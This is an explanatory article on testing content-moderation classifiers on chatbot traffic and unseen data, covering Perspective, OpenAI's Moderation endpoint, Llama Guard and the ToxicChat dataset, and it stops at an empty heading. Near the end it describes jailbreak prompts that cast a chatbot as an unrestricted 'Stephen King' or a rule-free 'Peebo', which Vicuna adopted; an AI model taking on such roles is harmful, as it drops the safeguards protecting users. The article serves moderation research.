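# Testing content moderation classifiers on real chatbot conversations and on data they were not trained on

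## What moderation classifiers do and how they are scored

A moderation classifier is a machine-learning model that reads a text and labels it as harmful or not under some policy. News sites and social networks use these models to screen what users post. Chatbot companies use them to check users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Developers trained most early classifiers on comments that people wrote to each other on websites. Chatbot conversations are a different kind of text, so a classifier that does well on comments may do badly on conversations. Whether a test reveals this depends on which texts the testers choose, who labelled them, and which score the testers report.

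### Prompts, responses and scores

A classifier usually outputs a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for text it rates as more likely to be harmful. Some classifiers give a separate score for each category of harm, such as threats or sexual content. The operator picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every text that scores above it. The operator separately decides whether to block flagged text, hide it or queue it for a human moderator. Perspective API's *How it Works* page recommends using the toxicity classifier, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, to help human moderators rather than replace them.

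*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treats judging a user's prompt and judging the chatbot's response as separate tasks. Llama Guard is Meta's guard model. A guard model is a moderation classifier built from a language model to check chatbot prompts, responses or both. In the paper's example, a user asks a harmless question about how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot gives a harmful response, suggesting that the user steal one from the zoo. Harmful prompts with harmless responses, such as a request for bomb-making instructions that the chatbot refuses, are at least as common in testing.

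Some rules apply only to responses. Under Llama Guard's policy, if a user expresses an intent to harm themselves, a supportive reply that lacks links to health resources counts as unsafe. A classifier given only the reply cannot apply that rule, because the user's statement of intent is in the prompt. Perspective and the other tools available in 2023 did not distinguish the user's words from the chatbot's, and Inan and colleagues gave this as one reason for building Llama Guard.

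Llama Guard writes "safe" or "unsafe", followed by codes for any categories the text violates. Like other language models, it assigns a probability to each word it might write, so the probability that the first word is "unsafe" can serve as a score to compare with a threshold.

### Where the early training data came from

Web-comment datasets are collections of labelled text that people wrote for other people on websites, forums or social media. One of the best documented comes from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) extracted 63 million talk-page comments from 2004 to 2015 and paid crowd workers to label 115,737 of them for personal attacks. At least ten workers judged each comment, and the majority decided its label. The researchers tried several wordings of the question and kept the one that produced the most agreement,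 but agreement was still modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A majority vote is more reliable than a single worker's judgment, but many borderline labels could easily have gone the other way.

In a random sample of Wikipedia comments, only 0.9% were personal attacks, which is too few to train a classifier on easily. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five from around the time of each block. Of these added comments, 16.9% were attacks. The combined dataset has a prevalence (the share of examples that are harmful) of 11.7%, more than ten times the rate on Wikipedia itself, because the researchers mixed the two samples.

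Jigsaw then trained toxicity classifiers on talk-page comments. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used 127,820 of them, which raters had marked as toxic or non-toxic. Perspective defines toxicity in essentially the same way as that paper, as a comment that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that this public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, whereas the raters' instructions let them mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition.

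The other large Jigsaw dataset is Civil Comments, named after a company that hosted comment sections for news sites and released its archive when it closed in 2017. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) describes 1.8 million comments, which crowd raters marked as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic". About 8% count as toxic. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) gives ten raters per comment, but Yue and Vance (2026) found in *"You" Is Not Toxic* that 66% of the 1.25 million comments they studied had four. The raters saw each comment alone, without the comment it replied to.

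A labelling policy is the set of harm categories, and the rules for where each begins, that people apply when they label a dataset. The Jigsaw policy works well for comment sections but badly for chatbots, because a polite request for help with a burglary is not rude and drives nobody out of a discussion. Chatbot texts also differ in length. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observed that texts sent to OpenAI's models were usually much longer than those in public datasets. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input, so harmful text past that point would not have affected the score. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective's published documentation does not mention this limit.

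Perspective still matters for reading the research because much of it uses Perspective as a baseline or a measuring tool. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the service's last day.

### Precision, recall, F1 and AUPRC

Suppose a classifier has gone through a test set in which people have already labelled every text. Recall is the share of the harmful texts that it flagged. Precision is the share of the flagged texts that really are harmful. The false positive rate is the share of the harmless texts that it flagged by mistake. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, their harmonic mean:

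F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier that flags everything has perfect recall but poor precision, so it cannot get a high F1 unless most of the test set is harmful. Accuracy, the share of texts labelled correctly, is nearly useless when harm is rare. On Civil Comments, for example, a classifier that never flags anything is 92% accurate.

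All of these scores are computed at a single threshold. Raising the threshold generally increases precision and lowers recall, and a poor choice can make a good classifier look bad. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The tester computes precision and recall at every possible threshold, plots one against the other and measures the area under the curve. The result depends only on how well the classifier ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

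A classifier that assigns scores at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence of harmful texts in the test set (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*). It flags harmful and harmless texts at the same rate, whatever the threshold, so its precision always equals the prevalence. An AUPRC of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance on a test set that is half harmful, but about seven times chance on one that is 7.1% harmful.

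AUPRC also needs a graded score. Inan and colleagues had to use precision, recall and F1 instead when they compared Llama Guard with GPT-4 and Microsoft's Azure moderation service, because neither of those two gave them a probability.

Jigsaw's researchers mostly reported a different measure, the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. Borkan and colleagues describe this area as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing always gives 0.5, and the proportion of harmful texts doesn't affect the measure. That makes it convenient for comparing datasets, but it can also hide how many false alarms moderators would have to review.

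### The same classifier at three prevalences

The table shows the results for a hypothetical classifier with 70% recall and a 2% false positive rate, run on 100,000 texts at three prevalences. The middle prevalence, 7.1%, is that of ToxicChat, a set of hand-labelled prompts from a public chatbot demo. The lowest, 0.17%, is the rate of hateful content in a sample of OpenAI's traffic.

| Prevalence | Harmful texts | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Precision | F1 |
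|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 97% | 0.81 |
| 7.1% | 7,100 | 4,970 | 1,858 | 73% | 0.71 |
| 0.17% | 170 | 119 | 1,997 | 6% | 0.10 |

The classifier has not changed between the rows. It catches the same share of harmful texts and makes mistakes on the same share of harmless ones, but in the bottom row there are so many harmless texts that the mistakes swamp the catches. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*, the formulas are:

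precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

F1 = 2*r* / (1 + *r* + *f*(1 − *p*)/*p*)

The second formula rearranges one in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024). Precision falls at low prevalence because the last term, (1 − *p*)/*p*, rises from 1 at 50% prevalence to nearly 590 at 0.17%. To reach even 50% precision at 0.17% prevalence without losing recall, the classifier would have to cut its false positive rate from 2% to about 0.12%, or one harmless text in 840.

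AUPRC also falls when prevalence falls. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) score one classifier at 50% and at 5% prevalence. Its average precision, a standard way of calculating AUPRC, falls from 0.918 to 0.463, and its F1 falls from 79.1% to 55.7%. They recommend reporting the prevalence alongside the score. Without it, readers can't directly compare F1 or AUPRC scores from different datasets.

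This can happen within a single website. The classifier in the table would have a precision of about 24% on the Wikipedia sample of random comments and 88% on the sample of comments from blocked users.

Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a dataset that was half toxic. A score of 0.7 therefore does not mean a 70% chance that a comment from ordinary traffic is toxic. Researchers nevertheless used cut-offs such as 0.7 to turn scores into labels, often without reporting the cut-off.

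This arithmetic assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay fixed. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) notes that neither depends on prevalence itself. However, both depend on which texts are in the test, and a test set full of harmless texts that look harmful will produce more false positives than ordinary traffic would. A change of dataset usually changes both difficulty and prevalence, and the formula can correct only for prevalence. Publishing recall and the false positive rate at a stated threshold at least lets readers work out the precision to expect at their own prevalence.

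### Five meanings of "held out"

Researchers test a classifier on "held-out" examples, which they kept out of its training. Baygin and colleagues, writing mainly about medical data, argue that researchers must hold out whatever will be new when the model is used. If a hospital wants to use a model on new patients, testing it on new scans of the old patients doesn't show how well it will work on new ones. Repeating that test many times makes the result more stable but doesn't fix this problem. For moderation classifiers, at least five things can be new, and the term "held out" covers all of them. They are ordered roughly from the weakest test to the strongest, and one test can combine several.

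Researchers usually test a classifier on a held-out split, which means they shuffle one dataset, train on most of it and test on the rest. Wulczyn and colleagues split theirs 3:1:1 for training, tuning and testing. A good test score is evidence that the classifier learned something beyond the individual training examples. It is weak evidence about how the classifier will do on other text, because the training and test data share the same website, raters and sampling. The two sets may not even be independent when examples come in clusters. If one angry user wrote five comments around the time they were blocked, a random split can put some in the training set and others in the test set.

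Testing on a held-out split can also miss a serious fault. The classifier of Dixon and colleagues reached a ROC area of 0.960 on held-out talk-page comments, but early versions trained on this kind of data gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the models had learned to treat it as a sign of toxicity. After the researchers added harmless examples to correct this, the held-out score was 0.959. The held-out score barely reflected the fault or the correction, so they needed a separate test set of 77,000 artificial sentences to measure them.

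Testing on another dataset from the same source is somewhat harder. For example, a classifier trained on one team's Wikipedia comments might be tested on Wikipedia comments that a second team sampled and labelled. If it still does well, its success probably did not depend on the first team's sampling method or raters. But both datasets contain comments by Wikipedia editors arguing about articles, so the result does not measure how well the classifier works on what people type to a chatbot.

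Testing directly for distribution shift, the difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it is later used on, requires test data from a service or population that contributed nothing to training. Errors do not always carry over from one source to another. Yue and Vance found that Claude Haiku 5.5, when it labels comments for toxicity, wrongly treats the word "you" as a sign of hostility. It flagged 12% of non-toxic news comments with no "you" and 51% of those with four or more. The same bias appeared on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages but not in dialogues between people and chatbots, so results from the four web sources would have been a poor guide to results on chatbot dialogues. Similarly, a classifier that does well on one chatbot's users may not do well on another's.

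Data from a new source is often labelled under a different policy, which makes a low score hard to interpret. The classifier may have misread the text, or it may have applied its own rules correctly while the test set's labellers applied different ones. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective's F1 against hand-coded political incivility in congressional tweets did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold. Some of that gap surely comes from the difference between toxicity and incivility, but we can't tell how much from the score alone. Matching the category names doesn't solve the problem because, as Inan and colleagues point out, two policies can share a category but set different standards for what violates it. Guard models can take a written policy as part of their input, so a fairer test is to give the model the test set's own rules and see whether it follows them. Even then,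 the model may apply those rules more or less strictly than the labellers did. When Yue and Vance gave Haiku the crowd raters' own question and definitions, it flagged 22% of the news comments, while 7.6% were toxic according to the crowd's labels.

The last possibility is to test on examples from a later period, which people wrote after the classifier's training data was complete. This largely rules out contamination, the presence of test examples or near copies in the training data, which is otherwise hard to exclude for a model trained on much of the web. It also includes new slurs, coded language and jailbreak prompts, which are prompts written to make a chatbot ignore its rules. However, if the later texts come from the same service under the same policy, the test reveals little about how the classifier performs on other services. The classifier must also stay fixed. Jigsaw retrained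 Perspective without numbering the versions, and when researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

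## OpenAI's 2022 classifier: public training text tested on user traffic

In 2022 OpenAI sold access to its language models through an API, which let other companies' software send text to a model and get text back. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI built a classifier to find harmful text in this traffic, and in August the company opened it to developers as the free Moderation endpoint. Most researchers at the time could test only on public text, but Markov and colleagues also had labelled samples of production traffic, meaning text that passed through OpenAI's service, so they could measure how badly a classifier trained on public text performed on that traffic.

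The traffic predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Some of it was probably conversational, since OpenAI's launch announcement, *New and improved content moderation tooling*, cites Inworld, a customer that makes AI characters. But developers also used the API for many other tasks, so the traffic is not equivalent to a log of chatbot conversations.

The classifier scores text separately in eight categories. Five are broad (sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm), and three cover severe cases (sexual content involving minors, threatening hate and graphic violence). OpenAI's labelling policy exempts sex education, neutral mentions of a group's identity, and hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. Outside annotators applied the policy, and OpenAI's auditors checked their work. For each category, the auditors relabelled ten texts that annotators had marked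 as harmful and ten that the model had scored above 50%. They used their own labels to calculate the annotators' F1 score, because accuracy is not very informative when harmful text is rare. Markov and colleagues do not publish these scores, so readers can't tell how noisy the labels are.

### Worked examples and rare harms

Texts in the production traffic were longer than public comments and included few-shot prompts, in which the user gives the model several worked examples of a task before the case it should complete. These examples can contain harmful text. A developer building an insult detector might paste in a dozen insults. Training data consisting only of single comments from Wikipedia or Twitter gives a classifier no examples of such prompts.

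Harmful texts were also rare. When Markov and colleagues drew production samples at random, 96.57% were safe in every category. Sexual content made up 1.49%, harassment 0.55%, violence 0.48%, hate 0.17%, self-harm 0.09% and threatening hate 0.03%. Elsewhere they give lower rates for user prompts, 0.04% for self-harm and 0.017% for threatening hate. Sampling error could explain the difference. The first set of figures comes from roughly 6,000 labelled texts, so 0.09% is five or six texts and 0.03% is about two, and counts that small can easily be off by a factor of two.

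### Choosing which texts to label

At these rates, an annotator who reads random traffic spends nearly all day on harmless text. Markov and colleagues instead used active learning, in which the current version of the model helps to pick the examples that people label next. Their procedure runs in a loop:

1. Draw a large random batch of production texts, mask personal information, and score every text with the latest model.
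2. Select texts from the batch by three routes at once. One route selects at random, which keeps part of the training data representative of real traffic. Another selects at random from texts that score above a threshold in some category, since these are likely to be harmful. The remaining route selects texts with scores closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain.
3. Pool the selected texts and reweight them according to their metadata, using the square root of the number of samples. If one group has 100 times as many texts as another, it gets 10 times the weight, so large groups crowd out small ones less.
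4. Have annotators label the texts, add them to the training data, retrain, and start again.

To test the procedure, the researchers started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds. In each round they trained a model, scored 500,000 production texts with it, and selected about 2,000 to label. They then repeated the experiment with random selection. About 40% of the actively selected texts fell into at least one harmful category, against 3.4% of the random ones. Self-harm made up 1.85% of the actively selected texts and 0.09% of the random ones, while hate made up 3.09% and 0.17%. Across the eight categories, the share was 10 to 22 times as high with active selection. The highest ratio, for threatening hate, rests on about two texts in the random sample, so "more than ten times" is a safer summary. Models trained on the actively selected texts also improved more in every category.

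Active learning is good at collecting more of the harms that the model already partly recognises, but slow to find those the model misses entirely. If the model confidently gives a harmful text a low score, only random sampling can select it, because the other two routes choose texts with high or uncertain scores. At 0.09% prevalence, a thousand random texts contain about one example of self-harm.

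### From public text to production traffic

The central experiment compared three training sets. The smallest had about 90,000 public examples from academic datasets and from web pages that OpenAI's annotators had labelled. The next added 69,000 synthetic examples. The largest also included 60,000 labelled samples of production traffic. Markov and colleagues trained three models on each set, using different random seeds, and averaged their AUPRC on a validation set of about 5,500 production samples.

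| Category | Public text | Public and synthetic | Public, synthetic and production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Sexual, involving minors | 0.592 | 0.779 | 0.911 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

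The mean AUPRC across categories rises from 0.38 to 0.46 with the synthetic examples and to 0.71 with the production samples. The first two columns test the classifier on a source that contributed no labelled training data. The last column is closer to an ordinary held-out split, because the training and test sets both contain text from OpenAI's users. All three columns use the same test set, so differences in prevalence don't affect the comparison.

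Many of the synthetic examples came from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The researchers filled the gap either with a demographic group, which made the sentence hateful, or with an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. They used these pairs because earlier versions of the model had confidently labelled the phrase "black women." as hateful. They think the model learned from the contrast that a group's name or a negative adjective alone does not make a sentence hateful, and its score for detecting hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551. But performance got worse when they generated twice as many synthetic texts as they had labelled examples and labelled the synthetic texts automatically by what the prompt had asked for.

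The hate row is probably better evidence of how much distribution shift contributed to the final jump than the self-harm row, where the jump is most dramatic. Markov and colleagues had trouble finding any public datasets on self-harm or graphic violence, so the model trained on public text may have failed mainly because it had seen few examples of either. Academic datasets contain plenty of hate, yet the model trained on public text still scored less than half as high in that category as the one that also had production data. Some of this gap must come from the labels, because the teams behind the academic datasets applied their own definitions of hate, while the production labels follow OpenAI's.

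The production samples also made the training set larger, which may explain part of the improvement. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the mean score by 0.07, while adding 60,000 production samples raised it by 0.26. This comparison is only a rough control for size because the synthetic texts targeted particular weaknesses. Adding 60,000 more public texts labelled under OpenAI's policy would have separated the effect of the source from the effects of size and labelling.

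The absolute scores are harder to interpret than the differences because Markov and colleagues do not state how common each harm is in the validation set, which determines the score expected by chance. If they drew the set at random, it contains about five self-harm texts, and 0.063 is around 70 times the chance score. If they drew it by active learning, self-harm might make up nearly 2% of the set, and 0.063 is only about three times the chance score. Active learning seems more likely, since a random set would contain just one or two examples of threatening hate, and scores to three decimal places would mean very little. Either way, a developer can't assume the classifier would score 0.843 for hate on live traffic.

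### Training on unlabelled traffic

A company with a new service often has plenty of user text but no labels for it. Markov and colleagues tried to use such text through domain adversarial training, which pushes a classifier to represent texts from two sources in the same way. The aim is for what the classifier learns about harm from labelled public text to carry over to unlabelled user text.

The model has three parts. A feature extractor *z* turns each text *x* into a list of numbers, its representation. A classification head predicts the categories of harm from that representation. A critic *c* also reads the representation and outputs a single number, which it learns to make as different as possible for the two sources:

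domain gap = | average of *c*(*z*(*x*)) over public texts − average of *c*(*z*(*x*)) over production texts |

While the critic trains to widen this gap, the extractor trains to close it and to help the classification head at the same time. The full objective, which the extractor and the classification head minimise, is:

classification loss + λ × (largest domain gap the critic can find)

The researchers set λ, the weight on the gap, to 0.01. They also kept each of the critic's parameters between −0.01 and 0.01, since otherwise it could widen the gap without limit by scaling up its output. With that restriction, the largest gap approximates a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of representations, which is roughly how far the points of one set must move to match the other. Unlike the classification loss, the gap can be computed without labels, using only the source of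 each text, so the researchers could use 100,000 unlabelled production texts.

When the training set had only public labels, the method raised scores in all eight categories, by 0.147 on average. The self-harm score rose from 0.063 to 0.281, and the graphic violence score from 0.165 to 0.453. The average gain was smaller when the training set included synthetic examples (0.075) and smaller still when it included labelled production samples (0.015). With those production samples, the method raised the self-harm score only from 0.621 to 0.632 and lowered the hate score from 0.843 to 0.818.

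The simplest explanation for the shrinking benefit is that the method substitutes for production labels. With 60,000 of them, the model can learn directly what harm looks like in production traffic and needs to infer less from public text. But the method still pushes the model to represent the two sources alike, which can erase useful differences. Markov and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't find a representation that worked very well for both. Differences in prevalence may add to the problem, though the paper doesn't test this. If one source contains far more hate than the other, a representation that makes the two sources indistinguishable has to blur some of the difference between hateful and harmless text.

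The result is still encouraging for a company that has no labels of its own yet. Adversarial training with public labels reached a mean of 0.53, better than adding 69,000 synthetic examples without adversarial training. Labelling real traffic raised the mean to 0.71.

### Tests on outside datasets

OpenAI could not release its production test set, for privacy and legal reasons, so Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective on public data. This data included four outside collections, which were TweetEval, a set of benchmarks made from tweets; Stormfront, from a white supremacist forum; Jigsaw, from a 2018 competition on toxic Wikipedia comments; and a set of Reddit posts from 2015. The table gives each classifier's AUPRC, and its last column shows whether the researchers treated the categories as matching or marked at least one of the two mappings as approximate.

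| Test set and category | Perspective | OpenAI | Category match |
|---|---|---|---|
| TweetEval, hate | 0.596 | 0.647 | Treated as matching |
| Stormfront, hate | 0.875 | 0.905 | Treated as matching |
| Jigsaw, identity hate | 0.664 | 0.689 | Treated as matching |
| Jigsaw, insult | 0.881 | 0.855 | Treated as matching |
| Jigsaw, toxic | 0.977 | 0.930 | Approximate |
| Jigsaw, obscene | 0.950 | 0.835 | Approximate |
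| Jigsaw, threat | 0.749 | 0.614 | Approximate |
| TweetEval, offensive | 0.792 | 0.702 | Approximate |
| Reddit, sexual | 0.896 | 0.942 | Approximate |

OpenAI's classifier beat Perspective at detecting hate in TweetEval and Stormfront, two datasets it was not trained on. It did worse than Perspective on four of the five Jigsaw categories, even though it was trained on about half of the Jigsaw data and tested on 5,000 examples from the other half. Markov and colleagues were not surprised, because Jigsaw built Perspective around its own categories. They took the result as further proof that the labels used in training should match those used in testing. Perspective may also have been trained on some of the test comments, a possibility the paper doesn't discuss.

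Some of the categories match only very roughly. OpenAI's classifier has no category for obscenity, so the researchers used its score for sexual content, which is unlikely to flag ordinary swearing. For "toxic" they used its harassment score. To measure Perspective's detection of sexual content, they took the highest of its scores for explicit sexual material, profanity and flirtation. They warn that these comparisons are not fair, and the warning applies to the classifier's win on Reddit as much as to its losses. The Reddit labels are also weak, because they are based on the forum where a post appeared and nobody read the individual posts.

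The hate results are therefore the best evidence of generalisation, but they are modest. The Stormfront test has only 478 examples, the margin is 0.03, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The TweetEval test is larger, with 2,970 examples, but Twitter was not a new source for the classifier. Its academic training data included many hateful tweets, which the researchers blamed when they noticed in internal testing that the classifier gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" symbol. All four outside collections are web-comment datasets and contain no chatbot text.

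### The released test set contains no user messages

Along with the paper, OpenAI released a test set of 1,680 examples, which researchers usually call the OpenAI Moderation dataset. Markov and colleagues took the examples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from text that language models generated. They state that the release includes no production data, although the name suggests messages that passed through OpenAI's moderation system. The dataset's connection to OpenAI's users is that its labels follow the same policy that annotators applied to the production traffic.

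Later papers nevertheless report scores on the OpenAI set next to scores on real chat data. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on both the OpenAI set and ToxicChat. *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* does the same for gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's guard model that takes a written policy as input. Reporting both scores is reasonable as long as readers remember that they measure different things. A high score on the OpenAI set shows that a classifier can apply something close to OpenAI's categories to web text and model-written text. The 2022 paper's central experiment gives reason not to assume that the same classifier will do well on user traffic.

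According to OpenAI's notes on the dataset, each example has a yes-or-no label for some or all of the eight categories, and a missing label means the answer is unknown. Many later studies reduce these to a single label, harmful or harmless. They have to decide how to treat the missing labels, because a text with no positive label is not necessarily harmless. The test set is in OpenAI's *moderation-api-release* (2022), a repository that dates from July 2022. Web data collected since then could include the examples and their labels, which would contaminate tests of any model trained on that data.

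### What OpenAI has reported since

In September 2024 OpenAI replaced the classifier with omni-moderation, a model based on GPT-4o that accepts images as well as text. The new model added two categories for advice on committing crimes, one specifically for violent crimes. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (OpenAI, 2024) gives "how to shoplift" as an example of what they cover. The 2022 policy had no category for such requests, although they are an obvious risk in chatbot use. OpenAI also reported a 42% improvement over the previous model on an internal test in 40 languages. In 2022 only about 5% of the training samples were in languages other than English.

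OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) adds scores by category. OpenAI still trains on de-identified real-world data selected by active learning and tests on production data, but it publishes scores only for public data. Compared with the 2022 figures on the released test set, the score for harassment rises from 0.619 to 0.832, violence from 0.737 to 0.875, and self-harm from 0.807 to 0.841, while hate stays at about 0.79. These comparisons are shaky because the new table includes the two crime categories, which the 1,680 examples do not label, so at least part of it must come from other data. OpenAI has also broadened its definition of violence from content that promotes or glorifies it to content that depicts it.

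Outside researchers can't settle the matter by rerunning the older text-only models, because OpenAI shut them down in October 2025 (OpenAI, *Deprecations*). OpenAI's current developer guide, *Moderation*, warns that upgrades may force developers to recalibrate rules based on the scores, and that a chatbot's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful request. For some subjects, including self-harm, OpenAI now uses small classifiers of this kind only as a first filter. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, they pick out possibly relevant content with high recall, and a slower reasoning model then reviews it.

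## ToxicChat: hand-labelled prompts from a public chatbot demo

OpenAI could not release its labelled user traffic, so outside researchers still needed a public set of real chatbot messages. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) published one in *ToxicChat*, with 10,166 prompts that people had typed into an online demo of the chatbot Vicuna. They call it the first toxicity dataset based on real conversations between users and AI. This is true only for chatbots built on large language models, because the 2021 dataset ConvAbuse already covered three older systems.

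### Collecting and labelling the prompts

Vicuna is a version of Meta's LLaMA model, fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared online. People used its demo anonymously, and the site warned that it collected their dialogues and might distribute them. The researchers took a random sample of conversations from 30 March to 12 April 2023 and kept only the first exchange of each. They dropped prompts of fewer than three words, filtered out non-English prompts (more than 99% of the dataset is English) and masked personal details such as phone numbers.

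Four of the researchers did the labelling themselves, because the prompts might still contain personal information that crowd workers should not see. They marked each chatbot prompt as toxic or non-toxic, using definitions from a 2019 competition on offensive language in social media. All four labelled a trial set of 720 prompts, during which they noticed some fairly harmless-looking prompts that try to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content. They added a second label for these jailbreak prompts.

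In the main round of labelling, two researchers read each prompt. The team discussed every conflict until it reached agreement, and used GPT-4 to look for toxic prompts that the human readers had missed. Inan and colleagues say that requiring the votes of at least three researchers for each label reduced label noise, but this rule can only have applied to the trial, since the main round had only two readers per prompt.

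To save work, the team first ran Perspective over 7,599 prompts and treated the 4,668 (61%) that scored below about 0.037 as non-toxic without reading them. The researchers read the other 2,931, then labelled a further 2,756 to enlarge the test set. After they removed unsuitable examples, 5,634 of the dataset's 10,166 prompts had human labels, according to a blog post by Lin and colleagues. The remaining 4,532 (45%) count as non-toxic only because Perspective gave them a low score.

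On the trial set, the filter missed one of 48 toxic prompts. (The reported toxicity rate of 7.22% implies 52 toxic prompts in 720; the paper does not explain the difference.) The filter would have removed about 437 trial prompts, so one miss suggests roughly 11 toxic prompts among the 4,668, but with only one case to go on, the true number could be anywhere from almost none to about 60. Even 60 would be tolerable in a dataset with more than 700 toxic prompts. A bigger worry is that the missed prompts are probably polite ones, because Perspective was trained on rude comments, and the researchers built the dataset largely to capture polite but harmful prompts.

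Overall, 7.10% of the prompts are toxic and 1.75% are jailbreak prompts.

### How far the labellers agreed

Lin and colleagues report 96.11% agreement on the trial set. This sounds nearly perfect, but about 93% of the prompts are harmless, so two people who handed out labels at random, at the right rate, would also agree most of the time:

chance agreement = 0.072² + 0.928² ≈ 0.87

Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for this:

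kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.961 − 0.866) / (1 − 0.866) ≈ 0.71

The calculation assumes that 96.11% is the average agreement between pairs of labellers, but the paper does not specify this. The figure also matches 692 out of 720, so it may be the share of prompts on which all four researchers agreed. Pairs would then have agreed more often than 96.11%, because half of the pairs still agree when the researchers split three to one, and kappa would be between 0.81 and 0.85. Kappa is good for this kind of task in either case. By comparison, Wulczyn and colleagues' crowd workers had an alpha of 0.45.

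However, the labellers were four colleagues on one project. Their agreement is evidence that they applied the policy consistently, but other people might draw the line elsewhere. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the prompts that its detector got most wrong. The ToxicChat labellers had marked "Tell me something risque" as non-toxic, along with a request for naughty lines to put a partner in the mood. They had marked as toxic a prompt in which the user calls the person in the next seat terrible and asks what the chatbot thinks. These labels would be hard to guess from a written definition of toxicity.

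### How prompts differ from web comments

Someone who writes a toxic web comment usually states a view, and the comment does harm when other people read it. People mostly ask chatbots for things. One of Lin and colleagues' examples is a polite request, with "please" and "thanks", for a ranking of races by IQ. The harm lies in the answer that the user wants. In another prompt labelled toxic, the user asks for the best version of Walter White's recipe. White is the chemist in the television series *Breaking Bad*, and without that information a classifier can't recognise the prompt as a request for drug-making instructions.

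Users also paste in material for the chatbot to work on. In one prompt that Hu and colleagues list, the user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether two texts mention the same people. The first text is an ordinary academic biography except for one degrading sentence about its subject. The labellers marked the prompt as toxic, although the task and nearly all of the text are harmless.

Fiction and role-play cause a different difficulty. In one jailbreak prompt, the user tells the chatbot that it is the real Stephen King, free of all restrictions, and may swear as much as it likes. In another, the user asks it to play "Peebo", a fictional chatbot with no ethical rules. Neither prompt contains a harmful request yet, so a moderator applying the standards of a comment section would find little to remove. Vicuna took on both roles, and as Stephen King it asked the user what to say.

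A chatbot's answer may be harmful even when the prompt is not. *@GrokSet* (2026) examines this in conversations with Grok, a chatbot that replies to users in public social media threads. The researchers saw no case where Grok complied with a direct request for something like bomb-making instructions. But it produced toxic text when users asked for a particular style, and it sometimes copied a user's profanity. A request for a style gives a classifier that reads only the prompt little evidence that the answer will be toxic.

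Some messages to chatbots are different. In *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) studied how people abused three earlier systems: Alana v2, a voice-based social chatbot; CarbonBot, which tried to sell carbon offsets to air travellers; and a version of ELIZA, a rule-based imitation of a psychotherapist. The dataset contains abuse by users, though Lin and colleagues mistakenly describe it as containing toxic outputs from these systems.

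Eight gender studies students labelled 6,837 messages, with at least three judging each one. Their agreement on whether a message was abusive was 0.69 (Krippendorff's alpha). The abuse targeted the system itself in 92% of cases, whereas only 47% of the abusive posts in a comparable set of tweets addressed the reader. Sexual harassment made up 40% of the abuse and sexism 19%. Attacks on sexual orientation, disability and origin, which are common on Twitter, were rare. The messages averaged only 5 to 7 tokens (words or punctuation marks), compared with 65 for Wikipedia comments.

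Whether chatbot messages are longer than web comments therefore depends on the chatbot. People typed little more than a line of chat to these older systems because the systems could do little with anything longer. Insults have persisted since then. *Illusions of Intimacy* found high harm scores in 27% of a set of dialogues between users and chatbots, and users introduced most of the harmful content.

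 The share rose steadily over the period that *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) covers.

### Existing tools at their default settings

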